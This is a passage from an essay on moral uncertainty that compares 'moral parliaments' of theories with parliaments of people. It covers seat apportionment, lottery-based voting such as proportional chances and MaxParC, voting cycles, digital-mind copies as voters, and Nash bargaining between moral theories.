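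Small changes in credence can also have perverse effects. Suppose an agent has 64.5% credence in utilitarianism, 21.3% in a theory of rights and 14.2% in egoism. With ten seats, the largest remainder method gives them seven, two and one. She then becomes slightly more confident in the theory of rights, so her credences are 63.9%, 22.1% and 14.0%. The method now gives them six, two and two. Utilitarianism has lost a seat to egoism, even though her credence in egoism has fallen, both absolutely and relative to her credence in utilitarianism.

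A method is population-monotone if it never takes a seat from a group whose weight has grown and gives it to one whose weight has shrunk. *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* (2021) notes that D'Hondt is population-monotone and the largest remainder method isn't. But *Stochastic apportionment* cites a theorem that no population-monotone method can guarantee every group its exact entitlement rounded either up or down, so the designers of a small parliament must give up one of these properties. Under the largest remainder method, a group can also lose a seat when the parliament gains one. If the weights are 43, 43 and 14, the method divides ten seats four, four and two, but eleven seats five, five and one.

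People can avoid some of this too. A simulated parliament could seat all hundred of them, and a real one could let each delegate cast as many votes as she has constituents. If a simulation's designers stop at ten seats for convenience, the group that loses the tenth seat can reasonably ask why. But some things can't be divided, however many delegates there are. For example, the European Parliament uses D'Hondt to distribute committee chairs among its political groups, and each committee has only one chair.

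### Giving a minority more than its share

Many assemblies of people deliberately don't allocate seats in proportion to population. Slovenia reserves two of the ninety seats in its National Assembly for its Italian and Hungarian minorities, each only a few thousand people. The European Parliament uses degressive proportionality, under which larger countries have more seats but also more residents per seat. Germany has 96 seats, or one per 870,000 people or so, and Malta has six, or one per 90,000 or so.

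There are three defences of these arrangements. Without them, a small minority might have no delegate, or might lose every vote that matters to it. Six seats also leave room for more than one Maltese party. And a country may have a claim to seats as a country, perhaps because it joined on those terms. All three defences depend on facts about people, such as what they have suffered or what others promised them.

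The British scientist Lionel Penrose gave a more mathematical reason in 1946. Suppose each constituency sends one delegate, who votes as the majority of her constituents wish, and each constituent is equally likely to be on either side. In a constituency of *n* people, the chance that one person's vote decides how the delegate votes is about √(2/(π*n*)), or about 1 in 1,250 for a million people and 1 in 2,500 for four million. For everyone to have equal influence, the delegate for four million people therefore needs twice the voting power of the delegate for one million, not four times as much. In general, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of her number of constituents.

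Penrose's argument for the square root assumes that people in the same constituency make up their minds independently. In the fund example, if all seventy supporters of P form one constituency and all thirty supporters of Q form another, nobody's vote is ever decisive within their constituency, so his argument no longer applies.

None of these rules works for theories. Suppose an agent has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, and she allocates seats by the square root of credence. Utilitarianism gets 75% of the seats. If she divides utilitarianism into ten variants with equal credence, they get about 90% between them. Splitting a theory gains seats under any rule that gives small theories more than their proportional share, and loses seats under any rule that gives large theories a bonus. Only proportional allocation keeps a theory's total share the same however the agent divides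 it. The problem is less pressing for groups of people, because a country such as Germany can't easily split into ten to gain seats.

Guaranteed seats for theories would be worse still. If every theory with any credence got one seat in a hundred, the theory that killing an insect is as bad as killing a human being would get one, and so would every variant of it anyone could think of. An agent may worry that her upbringing leads her to give unfamiliar views too little credence. If that is a good reason to give them more seats, it is also a good reason to give them more credence, and proportional seats would then be enough. Setting a minimum share of credence for winning any seats would simplify the agent's deliberations and exclude some fanatical theories, but it would also exclude a theory with 80% credence if she had divided it into versions that each fell below the minimum.

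### Drawing constituencies

Even strict proportion leaves open which people are counted together. Suppose the hundred people who own the fund, seventy for P and thirty for Q, live in ten districts of ten, and each district elects one delegate by majority. If three supporters of Q live in each district, Q gets no seats. If six of them live in each of five districts and none in the others, Q gets five. Q's thirty supporters can therefore get anywhere from none to half of the seats, depending on where people live and who draws the boundaries.

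Constituencies based on identity can have the same result. Suppose forty of the hundred people are livestock farmers, and Q has five supporters among them and twenty-five among the other sixty. If four delegates follow the majority of farmers and six follow the majority of everyone else, all ten vote for P. However, the farmers' delegates can point out that many of their constituents would lose their livelihoods if a campaign against factory farming succeeded, which delegates for P and Q may overlook. A group with a shared identity can also keep its delegates as the agenda changes, whereas the supporters of Q have no reason to stay together when the next question is where to build a hospital.

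If each delegate speaks for people who share a view, P gets seven seats and Q gets three. This arrangement is natural if people's claims concern the moral question itself, but it seems to require someone to sort the hundred voters into camps. The Method of Equal Shares, which *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes, avoids this sorting. Each voter gets an equal budget and names every candidate she approves of, and a seat costs one unit. With a hundred voters and ten seats, each voter has a tenth of a unit, so it takes ten supporters to pay for a delegate. Supporters of P can afford seven delegates and supporters of Q can afford three. A voter who approves of candidates from both camps can help pay for either, so nobody has to decide which camp she belongs to.

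A parliament of theories can only have constituencies based on shared views, since a theory has no district or identity apart from its claims. But an agent can make something like the district mistake if she groups theories into families. Suppose she has 51% credence in theories that judge acts only by their consequences. Within that family, theories with a combined 26% favour an option and theories with 25% oppose it. The remaining theories, with 49%, also oppose it. If the family's delegates vote as a bloc, the option wins by 51 to 49, although she has 74% credence in theories that oppose it. Newberry and Ord's delegates avoid this by voting individually.

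### Those without a vote

A parliament of theories can take account of beings who could never sit in a parliament of people. Kira's ten delegates for the welfare of all animals represent clams, and another agent's delegates might represent people who will be born in three hundred years. The number of delegates depends on the agent's credence that such beings matter, not on how many of them there are. The delegates consider how many there are when they decide what to bargain for. An agent who has no credence in any theory on which animals count will still leave them out, but if she is wrong to do so, her mistake is about ethics.

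A parliament of people can leave animals out even if everyone in it has the right view of them. The thirty supporters of Q argue on behalf of farm animals, but they have thirty votes because there are thirty of them. If they moved away, nobody would vote on the animals' behalf, even though there would be just as many animals, suffering just as much. The same is true of future people, and to some extent of young children and foreigners. If such beings have claims of their own, someone needs to appoint proxies for them in the parliament.

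It isn't clear how many seats the proxies should have. Farmers slaughter more than eighty billion land animals a year, about ten for every living person. If seats were shared out equally per head, living people would therefore hold a small minority, and future people could outnumber everyone else many times over. Each animal could count for less than a person, but setting its weight would require someone to answer the moral question that divides P from Q. Real institutions have mostly avoided this problem by letting proxies advise but not vote. Since 2016, for example, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but has no seat in the Welsh parliament.

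A hen also cannot tell her proxy that he has misunderstood what she wants. He has to rely on some account of what is good for hens, and two proxies may disagree about whether a longer life in a cage is better than a shorter one outdoors. A proxy for future people faces a further problem, because the parliament's decision may affect which people will exist. These proxies are therefore much like delegates for theories. The parliament could divide the animals' seats among rival accounts of animal welfare according to how credible each is, as a parliament of theories would. The total number of seats for animals would still depend on the strength of the animals' claims.

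### Adding constituents and inflating credences

Allocating seats by headcount gives each group a reason to grow. Most ways of growing are harmless. If the supporters of Q persuade twenty-one of the others, they fairly become a majority of fifty-one. Having many children to gain votes for a cause is slow, because the children can't vote for about eighteen years.

Digital minds could remove that delay. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from the fact that people can copy software quickly and exactly. If some software had conscious experiences and moral status comparable to ours, its numbers could overtake the human population within a fraction of a human lifetime. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to political control, including control over taxes, welfare payments and property law.

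Suppose one of the thirty supporters of Q is such a mind and makes forty-one copies of itself. Q now has seventy-one supporters and P has seventy. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if human beings could duplicate themselves at will, they would change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change is to make the original and its copies share a single vote, so that Q would still have thirty votes.

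This applies the rule for splitting a theory to people. When Tracy divides her credence among ninety-eight versions of prioritarianism, no version loses anything it had a claim to. But according to the argument from claims, a copy with its own experiences and plans is another person, with as strong a claim to influence as anyone. The copy had no say in being made, and even if it disagrees with its creator about everything after ten years, including Q, it will still have 1/42 of a vote.

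In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman propose for consideration the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. They also allow that a state might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to discourage people from making them. They reconcile these positions by saying that equal status does not always require equal treatment. They conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

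Regulating the creation of copies seems fairer, because it puts the burden on whoever wants to make them, but it helps little once the copies exist. Then either the copies have to accept less influence than their numbers would normally give them, or the original population has to accept losing control to whoever copied fastest. Sharing votes at least removes the political motive for copying, but it leaves later copies with less influence even if their creators had no such motive.

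Well-meaning people might create constituents too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might protect human interests by creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the arrangement. They acknowledge that designing someone's preferences to secure her consent may be objectionable in itself. If it is, the designers are at fault, and it would be strange to punish the resulting minds by ignoring their votes.

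Making copies gains no seats in a parliament of theories, so a dishonest agent has to inflate her credence in a theory. Suppose Kira wants the pork pie and reads only essays that deny that pigs matter, until her credence in the humans-only view rises from 40% to 55%. If the model uses her actual credences, that view now has fifty-five delegates and a majority. If it uses the credences she ought to have, the trick mostly fails, because she knows her reading was one-sided and should discount it.

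She may have wronged some pigs, and she has made herself less likely to act well by her own standards, but she hasn't cheated any theory. She can fix the problem by reading the other side and correcting the number. The population count in the other parliament needs no such correction, because all forty-one copies exist.

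## Proportional-chances voting

The delegates need a rule for reaching a decision. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a bloc of fifty-one delegates in a parliament of a hundred can ignore the other forty-nine. Newberry and Ord suggest proportional-chances voting instead. The delegates negotiate and vote, and then a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

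One could run this lottery by drawing a ballot at random. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship, because the voter whose ballot is drawn gets exactly what she wants. Newberry and Ord think the name doesn't fit their rule, because their delegates bargain before they vote. The winning ballot may be a vote for a compromise that the delegate accepted in exchange for other delegates' support.

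### What the delegates could agree on

In the fund example, seventy delegates represent P and thirty represent Q. Under plurality, the seventy get option A and have no reason to discuss anything else. Under the lottery, if nobody makes a deal, A has a 70% chance and B a 30% chance, which gives an expected value of 0.7 on P's scale and 0.3 on Q's. Option C is worth 0.8 on both scales, so both groups do better if all the delegates vote for it.

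But they can also do better in other ways, because they can agree to divide their votes between two options.

| Votes | Value on P's scale | Value on Q's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 70 for A, 30 for B (no deal) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100 for C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60 for A, 40 for C | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 10 for B, 90 for C | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Any deal that gives A up to 62 votes and C the rest is better for both groups than no deal, and so is any deal that gives B up to 12 votes and C the rest. The seventy will push for A to get more votes, and the thirty will resist. The voting rule gives both groups a reason to make a deal but doesn't determine which deal they make.

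In the harder case of Kira's dinner, Newberry and Ord expect the lentil curry to win. Under a lottery, the ten delegates for all animals have an incentive to talk others out of voting for the linguine with clams, and everyone except the forty delegates for human welfare has an incentive to do the same for the pork pie.

However, the other delegates also need a reason to agree. Suppose the twenty who object only to pork divide their votes equally between the linguine, which already has thirty votes, and the curry, which has ten. Without a deal, the pie gets 40 votes, the linguine 40 and the curry 20. The forty delegates for human welfare rank the curry last, so they would prefer the lottery to a deal on the curry. They might agree to the linguine. If the pie is worth 1 to them and the curry 0, the lottery is worth 0.4 plus 0.4 times the value of the linguine, so the linguine is the better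 deal if its value is above two-thirds. The ten delegates for all animals might also agree, if they think eating clams is much less bad than eating pork.

### Delegates who expect a lottery

A real lottery can pick an option that almost everyone opposes, so in Newberry and Ord's proposal the delegates believe a lottery will decide, but the agent takes the option with the most votes. She can stipulate that the delegates never find out because they are imaginary. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real delegates would see through the deception, at least over time.

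They hope this will keep the incentive to compromise and still protect minorities. But it protects a minority only if a compromise is possible. In the fifty decisions between views with weights of 10 and 90, for example, each decision matters as much as the others on both views, so the delegates for the smaller view have nothing to trade. These delegates believe they have a 10% chance of winning each vote, but they lose all fifty.

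Counting the votes in this way can also cancel a deal. Suppose the delegates for the fund agree on 60 votes for A and 40 for C. The thirty delegates for Q accept because they think this is worth 0.32, slightly more than the 0.3 they would expect without a deal. The trustee then counts the votes and chooses A, which is worth nothing on Q's scale. If the delegates had agreed to give C all their votes, she would have chosen C. Her decision depends on which deal they reach, which the rule does not specify.

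Their false belief can even hurt a majority. Splitting the vote does no harm in a lottery, because two similar options with 30 votes each have the same combined chance as one option with 60, but under plurality it can let a third option win. Suppose Kira's ten delegates for all animals persuade the twenty who object only to pork to vote for the curry. This would make sense if a lottery decided, because it would lower the chance of clams from 40% to 30%. But Kira actually goes by plurality, and the votes are now 40 for the pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry, so she orders the pie, which sixty of her delegates oppose.

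The result can be much worse. In the earlier example, a person is 90% sure of utilitarianism, divided equally among ten varieties, and 10% sure of egoism. Suppose each variety recommends a slightly different charity, but all ten condemn spending the money on herself, and the egoist delegates won't accept any compromise. The utilitarian delegates can't lower egoism's 10% chance by agreeing on one charity, so they have no reason to coordinate. Each charity gets nine votes, egoism gets ten, and she spends the money on herself. The parliament was supposed to avoid this verdict, which "my favourite theory" also gave.

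If the delegates knew that plurality would decide, the ninety utilitarians would immediately agree on a charity. But any majority could then ignore everyone else, which the lottery was meant to prevent. The agent therefore faces a dilemma, because delegates may waste their votes if they expect a lottery and refuse to compromise if they expect a plurality vote.

She could avoid the worst cases by holding a run-off between the two options with the most votes. She knows how each theory ranks them, so she wouldn't need to consult the delegates again. Egoism would then lose to any of the charities by 90 to 10, and the pie would lose to either of the other dishes by 60 to 40. The run-off wouldn't help the view that lost fifty times, because those decisions had only two options.

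In a parliament of people, the designers might use software delegates and keep them ignorant of the real voting rule. But they would also have to deceive the people the delegates represent, who would believe they had a 30% chance of winning when they had none. Many philosophers think a decision can be legitimate only if its rules are public.

### A one in ten chance of pushing George

The agent could avoid the dilemma by actually holding the lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this for choices between options that, unlike Jane's fortune, can't be divided. Each theory's representative gets a ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in the theory. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what each will do if she wins.

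With some contracts, the choice no longer depends on chance. In one example, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. The agent can block either shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others, or leave both open, which saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. She is equally torn between a view on which every animal's life counts the same and a view on which a canary's life counts for a quarter of a giraffe's. Without a contract, she would toss a coin to decide which shaft to block. On both views, leaving both shafts open is better than the coin toss, so the representatives agree to do that whoever wins.

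In their Trolley case, no contract is possible. A runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers. The agent can stop it only by pushing George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path, which would kill him. She has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push him and 90% credence in a theory on which that would violate his rights. One representative wants to make the push as likely as possible and the other wants to make it as unlikely as possible, so they have nothing to trade. The lottery therefore gives George a 10% chance of being pushed.

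Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this result. One finds it intuitively plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version of their theory, in which the representatives bargain as if there will be a lottery, and the agent then does whatever the lottery would have been most likely to select. In that version she leaves George alone. They argue that this change isn't arbitrary, because a theory of action under moral uncertainty should recommend a definite plan. They don't say which version is better.

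The case against a real lottery seems stronger. If the agent refuses to push George, she has a 90% chance of acting rightly. If she holds the lottery, that falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The lottery also doesn't hedge against error, since she still ends up either pushing him or not. If it selects the push, she has learned nothing about George or about morality, so she is still 90% sure that pushing him is wrong and has as much reason to leave him alone as she had before the draw.

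The lottery gives the two strangers a chance of survival they would otherwise lack. But if fairness entitles them to a chance, its size shouldn't depend on the agent's credence in a theory. A lottery based on their claims might give them a chance of one-half or two-thirds, whether her credence was 10% or 1%. And on the theory she thinks 90% likely, George has a right not to be pushed, which a fair draw doesn't remove.

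### Lotteries among people

A lottery between groups of people is easier to defend. Diamond's coin toss between two people with equal needs seemed fair because it gave each a chance. The philosopher Ben Saunders applied a similar idea to democracy in 2010. He imagined that everyone votes and a randomly drawn ballot decides the issue. Every voter has an equal chance of deciding it, so the procedure treats them as equals. Saunders concluded that neither democracy nor political equality by itself requires majority rule. Under his procedure, the group of ten who lost fifty votes to the ninety could expect to win about five of them.

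This kind of fairness exists only before the draw. If the hundred owners of the fund make no deal and a ballot for B comes up, the campaign against factory farming gets all the money. The seventy had a chance of winning, but they are a large majority who get nothing, and the only explanation is that another ballot came up. Newberry and Ord recognise that a lottery may look less attractive after the draw, particularly if an option that nearly everyone rejected has won. With a hundred voters, an option with a single supporter has a 1% chance of winning.

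The legal scholar Akhil Amar thinks lotteries suit some votes but not others. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984), he proposes that voters in each district cast ballots for a legislator as usual, and that officials then draw one ballot at random to decide the winner. Over many districts, a party's share of seats would probably be close to its share of votes. A party with 5% of the vote in every district would have about a 90% chance of winning between two and eight seats in a legislature of a hundred, and less than a 0.6% chance of winning none.

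District boundaries would no longer affect a party's expected number of seats. Majority elections in ten equal districts could give the thirty supporters of Q anything from no seats to five, but drawing one ballot in each district would give them three seats on average. Amar adds that candidates would have more reason to court minorities, because a candidate with 90% support would be much more likely to win than one with 51%.

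Amar argues against using the method to choose a governor. If 2% of people vote for eccentrics, about one legislator in fifty will be an eccentric, who can do little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. He also rejects the method for votes on individual bills, because the losers could propose the same bill again the next day and hope for a better draw. He argues that banning second votes would be foolish, because a legislature needs to be able to reconsider when circumstances change.

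Both objections apply to proportional-chances voting, which decides issues rather than filling a hundred seats. The objection about repeated votes applies less to the fund, because nobody can vote again on money already spent. But the fund's allocation is a single decision, so no other draws can even out the luck. An agent who holds a real lottery among her theories faces the same temptation as the legislators. If the draw goes against George, she can find a reason to draw again.

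Amar's proposal also doesn't give minorities a share of power within the legislature. Legislators would still pass laws by majority vote, so three delegates for Q could lose to seven delegates for P every time.

### Honest votes and kept promises

Another advantage of a random ballot for people is that it is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever do better by misreporting her preferences. Under plurality, by contrast, supporters of a small party often vote for the less bad of two large ones. If officials draw a single ballot to decide the outcome, a voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, so she should name her true favourite.

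The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that few other lotteries have this property. When there are at least three options, a strategy-proof rule must be a lottery over simple rules. Under each of these simple rules, either one voter's ballot decides the outcome or only two options can ever win. If the strategy-proof rule must also choose an option whenever all the voters rank it first, it must be random dictatorship.

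Under random dictatorship, an option that is everyone's close second choice gets no votes. Proportional-chances voting lets delegates negotiate a compromise on such an option, but they can gain by lying about how much it is worth to them. Suppose the seventy supporters of P claim that C is worth only 0.65 to them. If the thirty believe this, they will think that the seventy prefer the lottery to C and will only accept a deal that gives A at least 15 votes. The lie raises the true value of the deal to the seventy from 0.8 to 0.83 and lowers its value to the thirty from 0.8 to 0.68.

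Negotiators can also break their promises. Suppose all hundred people agree to vote for C, and the ballot is secret. The table shows what happens if one or both groups vote for their favourite option instead.

| What the groups do | Value to the seventy | Value to the thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote for C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The seventy vote for A, the thirty for C | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| The seventy vote for C, the thirty for B | 0.56 | 0.86 |
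| The seventy vote for A, the thirty for B | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Each group does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other group does, but if both break it they are back where they started. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Neither problem arises for the trustee. She can work out what C is worth according to P without asking anyone, and she can stipulate that her imaginary delegates keep their word. Newberry and Ord point out that stipulation can remove several defects from an imaginary parliament, including strategic voting. A parliament of real people needs a rule that works without such stipulations.

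In 2007, Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, asked a mailing list on election methods which method would elect a compromise instead of the majority's favourite even if voters acted strategically. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) recall in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that it soon became clear that no method without chance would work, but that the list's members quickly found several lotteries that did.

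*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) develops a lottery called Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC). Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and the ratings work as conditional promises. A voter who rates an option at 13 promises to approve it if fewer than 13% of voters do not approve it. A rating of 100 is an unconditional approval, and a rating of 0 is a refusal. The organisers work out who approves each option, then draw one ballot at random. The winner is the option with the most approvals overall among those that the voter who cast it approves.

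Suppose each of the hundred owners of the fund rates her favourite at 100, C at 1 and the remaining option at 0. A rating of 1 means that she approves C only if all the others do. Since all hundred give C this rating, they all approve it, and C wins whichever ballot is drawn. If the thirty supporters of Q now withdraw their approval, hoping that the seventy will keep theirs, the seventy's approval lapses automatically. The result is the lottery between A and B, which gives the thirty 0.3 instead of 0.8.

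Heitzig and colleagues prove a similar result for three groups with different favourites. If every group likes a common compromise well enough, there is a set of ballots under which it is certain to win and no group or alliance of groups can do better by voting differently. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, because a voter's best ballot still depends on what she expects the others to do. In the fund example, she gains nothing by rating C above 0 if everyone else rates it at 0. If the only available compromise suits just two of the groups, it can win with their combined chance, and the third group's favourite keeps its own chance.

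### Simulated voters and paid volunteers

Heitzig and colleagues tested the rule in almost three million simulated decisions, with varying numbers of voters and options. They compared five majoritarian methods, including plurality, with five that use chance to give each group power in proportion to its size, including MaxParC and a plain random ballot. The simulated voters took part in opinion polls and a main vote, and could sometimes revise their ballots. Some voted sincerely, some followed rules of thumb or learned by trial and error, and some coordinated their strategies.

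Average satisfaction was about 67% under most of the majoritarian methods, 61% under MaxParC and 57% under a random ballot, on a scale where a voter's least favourite option scores 0% and her favourite 100%. Under MaxParC, the most likely winner had, on average, a 69% chance of winning.

In Heitzig and colleagues' simulations, only about 19% of the decisions made with MaxParC had a certain winner, and in the rest at least two options could win. That doesn't fit well with the statement in their conclusions that MaxParC leaves coin flips for rare occasions. MaxParC relied much less on chance than a random ballot did, but groups that adopted it would still often have to accept the result of a random draw.

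They also argue that fairness lowers average satisfaction only slightly. They compared MaxParC with range voting, a majoritarian method in which the option with the highest total score wins. In more than three-quarters of the simulated decisions, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times as large as the loss in average satisfaction from switching to MaxParC. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap MaxParC would close. Their measures of welfare also use each voter's expected satisfaction before the draw, so an even chance of winning or losing counts the same as a guaranteed, moderately good result. The measures don't reflect the inequality between voters after the draw.

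In an online experiment in 2021, 616 paid volunteers voted in changing groups of five on how to share points worth a cent each. Computer players filled empty places in about half the rounds. Each round had five options. One favoured three of the five players, two favoured the minority and two were compromises. Participants played eight rounds with plurality and eight with MaxParC, then chose a method for the last two rounds.

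Only 32% chose MaxParC, although more than 68% agreed that it was fair. Heitzig and colleagues had calculated that 44.8% would choose it if everyone were rational and selfish. Some of the shortfall may be due to confusion, since people who found MaxParC difficult were more likely to choose plurality. Participants were also much more likely to choose plurality if the experimenters had placed them in the majority more often, or if they had earned more under plurality. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the shortfall, because more risk-averse participants were less likely to choose plurality.

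So people can regard a lottery as fair and still vote against it when they expect to win without one. The seventy supporters of P would probably do the same if they could choose the rule after learning that they were the seventy. The trustee has no such conflict of interest, since she doesn't side with any of her theories.

Heitzig and colleagues recommend their methods for frequent decisions with modest stakes, so that luck evens out over time, and only when none of the options would violate anyone's basic rights. These conditions rule out much of what a moral parliament might discuss. In the Trolley case, for example, the delegates disagree about whether one of the options violates George's rights, and the parliament would have to settle that question before it could hold the lottery.

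### Votes that go round in a circle

Newberry and Ord concede that their parliament, which chooses the option with the most votes, has a major theoretical defect. Suppose an agent has equal credence in three theories that rank three options as follows.

| | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

If she has to choose between X and Y, two-thirds of her delegates vote for X. Between Y and Z, two-thirds vote for Y, and between Z and X, two-thirds vote for Z. The parliament therefore ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, which is a Condorcet cycle. The delegates can't avoid this by negotiating, because they consider each choice separately and each has only two options.

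This can leave the agent worse off. Suppose she has Y, and someone offers to exchange it for X for a small fee. Two-thirds of her delegates think the exchange is worth the fee, so she accepts. For the same reason, she pays to exchange X for Z, and then Z for Y. Her own choices have left her with what she started with, minus three fees, which is worse on all three theories.

If the parliament considered all three exchanges together, the delegates would see that the exchanges achieve nothing. Newberry and Ord point out that the problem would disappear if the parliament met only once and planned the agent's whole life, but no one could work out what it would decide. They also think a defect of this kind is almost unavoidable for any approach that, unlike MEC, avoids fanaticism.

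When the delegates represent three equal groups of people, the group can waste money in the same way. But no member has contradictory preferences, and it is less clear that a group has to be consistent than that one person should be. The more serious harm is that whoever sets the agenda can choose the winner. Z wins if the chair puts X against Y and then the winner against Z, but Y wins if she starts with X against Z and then puts the winner against Y. When Z wins, two-thirds of the people prefer Y and can complain that the chair's agenda decided the outcome. Drawing a single ballot at random from everyone's would remove that power, since each option would have a one in three chance of winning.

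Cycles can also help people who lose. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that where majorities are cyclical, no victory is final, because the losers can always join with some of the winners to replace the result. This gives them a reason to keep taking part. The ten people who lost fifty votes in a row could not do this, because the ninety agreed every time.

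## Bargaining between theories

The delegates for the fund could make many deals, and proportional-chances voting doesn't determine which one they would choose. Economists have a standard method for questions like this, the Nash bargaining solution, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral theories. Their model derives an agreement directly from the agent's credences and the values of her options, without a vote.

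### The weighted Nash formula

The mathematician John Nash proposed the solution in 1950 for people who can all gain by cooperating but disagree about how to do it. A bargainer's gain is what she gets from an agreement minus what she gets if the talks fail. Economists call the result of failed talks the disagreement point. In Nash's solution, the bargainers choose the agreement with the largest product of gains. For example, two bargainers would choose an agreement that gives them gains of 4 each (a product of 16) over one that gives them gains of 2 and 6 (a product of 12).

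Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight the gains by credence. An agent with credence in *n* theories chooses the option *a* that maximises

(u₁(*a*) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(*a*) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(*a*) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here uᵢ(*a*) is the value of option *a* according to theory *i*, dᵢ is the value of the disagreement point according to that theory, and pᵢ is the agent's credence in the theory. The options include lotteries, whose value according to a theory is their expected value. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point according to every theory.

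Maximising this product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, whereas MEC averages the values themselves. On a logarithmic scale, raising a gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 4 to 8. The formula therefore tends to favour options that are fairly good on every theory over options that are excellent on one and poor on another.

Nash proved that his solution, without the weights, is the only one that meets four conditions. Changing the units or the zero point of a bargainer's scale doesn't change the agreement. No other available agreement is better for one bargainer and at least as good for all the others. Bargainers in identical positions do equally well. Removing an option that the bargainers wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the agreement either. Weighting by credence drops the condition about identical positions, because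 a theory with more credence should do better than a rival in the same position.

### Choosing the disagreement point

When a union negotiates with an employer, there is a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree, although either side may try to change it by making threats. Theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense. The trustee's delegates for P and Q are imaginary, so nothing happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the modeller has to choose a disagreement point, and should judge the choice by whether the resulting advice is satisfactory.

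They consider three main candidates. The anti-utopia point combines the worst available result on each theory. In the fund example, this is 0 on both scales, although no way of spending the money would be worth 0 on both. The random dictator point is the expected result of picking one theory at random and following it, with each theory's chance of being picked equal to the agent's credence in it. In the example, this is 0.7 on P's scale and 0.3 on Q's. The third candidate is an outside baseline, such as doing nothing. Suppose that any money the trustee doesn't spend goes to a hospital, an outcome worth 0.6 on P's scale and 0 on Q's.

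Let *c* be the chance of option C, with the rest of the probability going to A. The lottery is worth 1 − 0.2*c* on P's scale and 0.8*c* on Q's. The random dictator point is worth 0.7 to P and 0.3 to Q, so the gains over it are 0.3 − 0.2*c* and 0.8*c* − 0.3. The formula maximises (0.3 − 0.2*c*)^0.7 × (0.8*c* − 0.3)^0.3, which gives *c* = 0.7125.

| Disagreement point (P, Q) | Agreement | Value on P's scale | Value on Q's scale |
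|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia (0, 0) | C for certain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random dictator (0.7, 0.3) | 71% C, 29% A | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Hospital (0.6, 0) | 60% C, 40% A | 0.88 | 0.48 |

With the anti-utopia point, C wins outright whenever the trustee's credence in P is between 20% and 80%. The other two points are better for P's delegates, who then have less to lose if the talks fail. The trustee's credences and the values of her options are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the modeller's choice of point.

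Another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples shows a weakness in the anti-utopia point. Abdullah, who runs a grant programme, divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications.

| Application | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
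| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credences in the two theories are equal. Before he receives the application for the rat experiment, the worst results on the two theories are 10 and 0, and the formula selects the disease programme. The rat experiment lowers the first figure to −50, and the formula now selects cash. Abdullah would never fund the experiment, since it is no better than the leaflets on either theory and much worse on one, but the application has changed what he funds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst results only from the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved on by one theory's standards without doing worse by another's. The rat experiment isn't on the frontier, so the formula selects the disease programme whether or not anyone proposes the experiment.

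### The market model

In the market model that Kaczmarek and colleagues apply to Torn Up, each theory's representative has a share of the money in proportion to the credence in her theory. The disagreement point is what happens if the representatives make no deal and each spends her share as her theory recommends. In Torn Up they have nothing to trade, so the 60/40 split stands. The weighted formula also gives 60/40 in this case if the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, but it gives 65/35 if the disagreement point is a gift of nothing, worth 0 on both theories.

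If each option's value is proportional to the money spent on it, the market model's disagreement point in the fund example is worth 0.7 on P's scale and 0.3 on Q's, the same as the random dictator point. But Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original, unweighted formula, so credence affects the result only by setting each representative's share of the money. The representatives then agree to spend about 94% of the money on C and 6% on A, which is worth about 0.81 on P's scale and 0.75 on Q's. In the weighted calculation, the trustee's confidence helps P's delegates twice, by giving them a better fallback and a larger exponent.

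Kaczmarek and colleagues say the choice between the two formulas is unimportant for their purposes, but leaving out the weights also gives up clone independence. Suppose the trustee divides P into two identical copies, each with 35% of her credence. The copies still own 70% of the money between them, but P's gain now appears twice in the product. The share spent on C falls from 94% to 75%, and with ten copies it would fall to 48%. Putting the weights back would solve this, but then credence would count twice again.

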